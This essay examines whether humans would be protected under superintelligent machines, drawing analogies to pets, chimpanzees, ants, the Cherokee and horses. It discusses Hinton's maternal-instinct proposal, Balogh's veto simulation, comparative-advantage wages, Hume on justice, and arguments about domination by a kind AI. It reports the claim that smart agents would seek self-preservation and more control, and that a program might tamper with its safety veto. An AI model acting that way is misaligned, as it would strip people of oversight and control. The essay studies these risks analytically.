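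Being useful to people does little to protect an animal. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time because people want meat and eggs, but a chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks. Pets usually do better. The economist Noah Smith (2026) points out in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that people generally keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves, which they can train and, if necessary, restrain. People would be similarly easy for a superintelligence to control.

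Children and pensioners have a further protection, because somebody stronger than the people they depend on can step in. A court can take a child away from cruel parents, and a pensioner can sue a fund manager who steals from her. If superintelligent machines held all the power, only another machine could step in for us.

### How chimpanzees have fared

Perhaps a million chimpanzees lived in Africa around 1900, though there was no census. Conservationists estimate that 170,000 to 300,000 remain. The western chimpanzee population fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014. A similar decline among humans would leave about 1.6 billion of us. Farmers, loggers and miners took over chimpanzee habitat for their own use, hunters killed chimpanzees for meat, and diseases such as Ebola killed many more.

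Even people who are fond of chimpanzees have killed some by accident. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, researchers spent years getting chimpanzees used to humans, and several of the animals then died of respiratory viruses that people had brought in. But the researchers also kept poachers away, so chimpanzees survived better near the research site than in much of the forest.

Laboratory chimpanzees have gained more from human sympathy. In the 1990s American laboratories held about 1,500 of them and had infected some with hepatitis or HIV. Britain stopped licensing experiments on great apes late in that decade, and the European Union banned such experiments in 2010 except in emergencies. The US National Institutes of Health decided in 2013 to retire most of its research chimpanzees and in 2015 to retire the rest.

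By then, an expert panel had found most of this research unnecessary, so people lost little by ending it. They would lose much more by giving up farmland and mines, and they have mostly declined to do so. If machines treated us as we have treated chimpanzees, they might stop experimenting on us long before they stopped taking our land.

Chimpanzees did nothing to bring about these reforms. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to recognise a captive chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person, because chimpanzees cannot take on legal duties. Because people can take on duties and argue their own case, they could defend themselves better than chimpanzees have, provided the machines had some reason to listen.

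### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should build such a reason into the machines. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

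A superintelligence could probably rewrite its own code, so Hinton's proposal works only if the machine wants to keep its instincts. He explained why it might at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). A mother whose baby cries at night may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. In Toronto the same year, Hinton said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

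A baby's control over its mother is narrow. Crying gets it fed and picked up, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether a surgeon operates on it. Babies grow up, and parents expect to hand over control to them, but one of Hinton's slides in Toronto described machines that want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that people would remain dependent on the machines.

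Maternal care also fails in some circumstances. The foundling hospital in Paris took in more than 7,000 babies in 1772, many of them from parents too poor to keep them, and most of the babies died. A machine's care for people would have to last even when looking after them took a lot of resources.

In November 2025 Hinton said that work on his mother-child proposal had not really begun. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried it in a tiny simulated world. When people in this world get thirsty, a program has to bring them water within two steps, but it also earns rewards for a task of its own. Another program, the "mother", teaches it which actions harm people and then leaves. Balogh proved that if nothing in a program's goals or inputs depends on what happens to other people, it will learn the same behaviour whether or not that behaviour harms them, so care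 has to come from outside the program.

One way to build care for people into a program is to multiply the reward for each action by a score for how acceptable the action is. As a simplified example, suppose that bringing water to a thirsty person has a reward of 3 points and a score of 1, while ignoring the person to work on the program's own task has a score of 0.2. If the reward for the task is more than 15 points, 0.2 times that reward is greater than 3, and the program lets the person go thirsty. Balogh instead used a veto, which rules out unacceptable actions however large their reward. With the veto, the programs did no avoidable harm in 486 trials.

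This result is useful for building care, but it assumes the program can't tamper with the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether a program would choose to keep the veto. That question is the most important part of Hinton's proposal for a machine that can rewrite itself.

### Would machines trade with us?

If machines had something to gain from people, they wouldn't need to love them to treat them well. Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that humans would trade with ants if we could talk to them, in answer to the common objection that we don't.

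A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, and Grace guesses that $5 worth of sugar would be attractive pay. A colony that size could carry off about 70 grams of crumbs a day, which she thinks is more than falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could earn more by cleaning the insides of pipes or driving pests off crops. We can't take these services by force, because killing ants gets us only their dirt and a few crumbs. But we can't tell them what we want, and they may not be able to keep a commitment for five minutes.

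Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails because AI can communicate with us. We might not understand most of a superintelligence's ideas, but we would need very few of them to make a useful deal. If people could make ants understand "go over there and we won't kill you", both sides would gain. She admits that ants have one advantage over us, because they can do many things that people can't, whereas machines may eventually do everything that people do.

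Being able to talk and trade has not always protected people. The Cherokee sold deerskins to Europeans for generations. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and soon published a bilingual newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. But the Georgians wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold on it, and the Cherokee had nothing to sell that the Georgians valued as much. In 1838 the US Army forced the Cherokee west, and several thousand died.

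### What an hour of work would be worth

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a more general reason to expect that people would still have something to sell. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some tasks than in others.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook two meals. To cook a meal, the machine gives up drafting five contracts, while the person gives up drafting half of one. If she cooks for eight hours and trades the machine 16 meals for 40 contracts, she gets five times as many contracts as she could have drafted herself. The machine drafts 80 contracts in the 48 minutes it saves and has 40 left after giving her the other 40.

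The calculation assumes that the machine's time is scarce. If anyone can rent another machine for $1 an hour, 20 meals cost $1 to cook, or 5 cents each, and nobody has to pay a person more than that. The most she can earn in an hour is

$$w_{\max} = \frac{q_h}{q_m} \times c$$

where *q*ₕ and *q*ₘ are the amounts that a human and a machine produce in an hour, and *c* is the cost of an hour of machine time. In this example she can earn at most 10 cents an hour by cooking and one cent by drafting contracts. Cooking is still her best choice, as the principle predicts, but a full day of it brings in 80 cents. As the economics website Econlib notes, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains from trade.

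Her wage would be much higher if machine time stayed expensive. If chips or electricity were so scarce that an hour of machine time cost $200, she could earn up to $20 an hour by cooking. So the principle is some reason for hope about a period when machines are very capable but still few.

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that machines might replace human workers as tractors had replaced farm horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers switched because a tractor did the same work for less than it cost to feed the horses, even though the horses could pull as well as before and were easy to direct.

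Bostrom also uses horses to make this point. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to part of his book, summarises his conclusion that wages would fall to roughly the price of machines that could replace people, perhaps below what a person needs to live. The guide also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to complement some workers and make them extremely rich. Those workers would pay other people well to be their therapists, motivational coaches and companions.

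Cowen may be right that customers will want human beings for such jobs, in which case no machine could compete, however cheap. But the jobs depend on rich customers, and if machines also replaced the work those customers do, the customers' money would have to come from something they owned.

Low wages would matter less if the price of everything people needed fell just as far. Machines would probably make many things cheaper, but they would also compete with people for land and energy. Solar companies in the American Midwest often offer farmers around $1,000 a year for an acre that would rent for under $300 as a maize field. In the same way, machines could legally outbid people for land needed to grow food and use it to generate electricity.

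### Living on capital

People who own land or shares can live without wages. Hanson compares people among far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. She has few skills to offer, so she looks for low prices and neighbours who respect her property, and cares much less whether they share her values. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves. People would no longer be central, but even a small share of such a rich economy could buy a comfortable life.

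Many people have no savings, so this would protect them only if somebody gave them a share. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at age 18 and bar them from selling it immediately.

The British aristocracy shows how owners can lose influence without losing their property. In the 1870s, roughly 7,000 families owned about four fifths of the land in the British Isles, and landowners still dominated Parliament. Much of the new wealth from industrial growth went to the owners of new firms, though landowners had seemed well placed to profit from it. Cheap imported grain reduced farm rents, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over legislation. Many aristocrats remained financially comfortable but no longer ran the country.

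The same thing could happen to people in an economy of machines. Suppose people own everything at the start, and the economy then grows by 30% a year. Their holdings grow by only 20%, because they spend part of their income and miss many of the best new investments. After twenty years they are 38 times as rich but own only a fifth of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. Governments could prevent this outcome by forbidding machines to own anything. Humanity's share would then stay at 100%, though a few people might hold nearly all of it, and the owners would still depend on machines to manage it.

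Hanson's proposal also requires the machines to apply the same law to us as to themselves. American settlers had reliable property rights among themselves, but in 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native nations could sell their land only to the government. Machines could similarly respect one another's property for centuries while applying a different rule to ours.

### Gentleness without justice

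The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), doubted that property rights could exist between such unequal parties. He thought people respect each other's possessions because everyone benefits from the practice. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He argued that we would be obliged out of humanity to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice, and that they could keep their possessions only with our permission.

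Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and reads it as making rough equality of power a condition for justice. *Hume on Resentment* observes that Hume describes the creatures' position in social terms, such as command, obedience and possession, but denies that we could have a society with them, because society requires some degree of equality.

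Hume's argument is more convincing as a prediction than as a moral principle. A thief who robs a severely disabled man wrongs him even if the man can't retaliate. But when nobody can make the stronger side keep the rules, it may well stop keeping them. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

In the same passage, Hume noted that in many nations men denied women all property and had the combined strength to enforce this, but that women could often win over individual men and so break up the alliance against them. People under several superintelligent machines might likewise find a way out by winning allies among the machines, but they would have nobody to win over if there were only one machine, or many copies of one.

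### Could a machine matter more than a person?

Hume's creatures lack power, but they reason as we do. Some philosophers have asked whether a being with greater abilities than a person could also have a higher moral status. If so, it might be permissible to sacrifice a person to save such a being, much as most people now think it is permissible to kill mice to develop medicines.

Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancing people's abilities would probably not create anyone of higher status. On his view, anyone who can give reasons and respond to them has the full status of a person, and being better at this doesn't raise it. Similarly, a citizen who understands politics very well still has one vote.

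Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that a moral status higher than ours is quite possible. Rocks have no moral status, mice have some and people have more, and he saw no good reason to assume that the series stops with us. We may be unable to say what would earn a higher status, just as a mouse can't understand what earns ours. Agar concluded that creating beings with that status would be wrong, since ordinary people might have to make sacrifices for them.

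Thomas Douglas, also in 2013, agreed that Buchanan had not ruled out higher status, and that ordinary people might lose some of their protection from harm. But he argued that the new beings would have more protection than anyone has now, so protection across all beings need not be worse overall. That gain would not help the people who had lost protection.

Agar's argument has the same weakness as some arguments for the ladder view of understanding, which is that it extrapolates from only two steps. The step from rocks to mice added the ability to feel pain, and the step from mice to people added the ability to give reasons for actions. Nobody has said what a third step would add. If we couldn't understand that step even in principle, we also couldn't check a machine's claim to have taken it.

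Hinton questions the practice of ranking beings by intelligence. In Tenerife he remarked that humans consider themselves more intelligent than chickens and therefore give chickens no rights. This principle is awkward for humans to defend if machines are about to become more intelligent than they are, because it would also justify denying rights to humans.

Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist writing for *Arab News*, hopes that machines will not dominate us, because very high intelligence may favour kindness. His evidence is that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. Human treatment of other animals is evidence against this, since humans are much more intelligent than any other animal and kill more than 70 billion chickens a year.

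### Would a kind ruler be enough?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later welcomed the idea of being the family pet. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains with an analogy why it matters whether Wozniak is right to welcome this. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

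In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even the kindest superintelligence would be a disaster. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A dog with the run of the house, for example, is still at its owner's mercy. Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow expects that people would pander to it as dogs and cats do to us.

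Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) shows how the comprehension gap would make this worse. Rost tests rule by a superintelligence with limited powers against six conditions, including accountability and people's ability to correct the ruler, and finds basic failures on four. He thinks better institutions might repair two of these by limiting the machine's responsibilities and making the system more resilient. They could not repair the other two, because people could not follow the reasons for decisions and could never effectively contest them. Courts, elections and audits are now separate checks on a government, but under a superintelligence they might all fail together, since each depends on people's ability to judge what the ruler is doing.

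Luck objects that Sparrow's argument would also imply that we should all hope God doesn't exist, since God could interfere in our lives whenever he liked and nobody could remove him. Luck also imagines a future in which technology has made humanity rich and corrupt, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. He thinks a world with a machine that could overrule them and prevent this would be better, even though its people would be less free. He points out that parents also have power over their children that the children can't control.

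The alien example justifies much less than complete domination. A constitutional court can block an atrocity without running the country, and citizens can amend the constitution or eventually replace the judges. The comparison with God also assumes too much about machines. Luck's God is good by definition, whereas a machine would be good only if its developers succeeded in making it so. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

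How much people would lose under a kind machine also depends on what they have now. A farmer in a poor dictatorship already lives under rulers she can't remove. A kind machine might cure her children and double her harvest without making her less free by Pettit's definition. A citizen of a working democracy would give up much more freedom for the same benefits. But the farmer would lose something too, because dictatorships often end and a machine need never die. Spain, for example, held free elections within two years of Franco's death.
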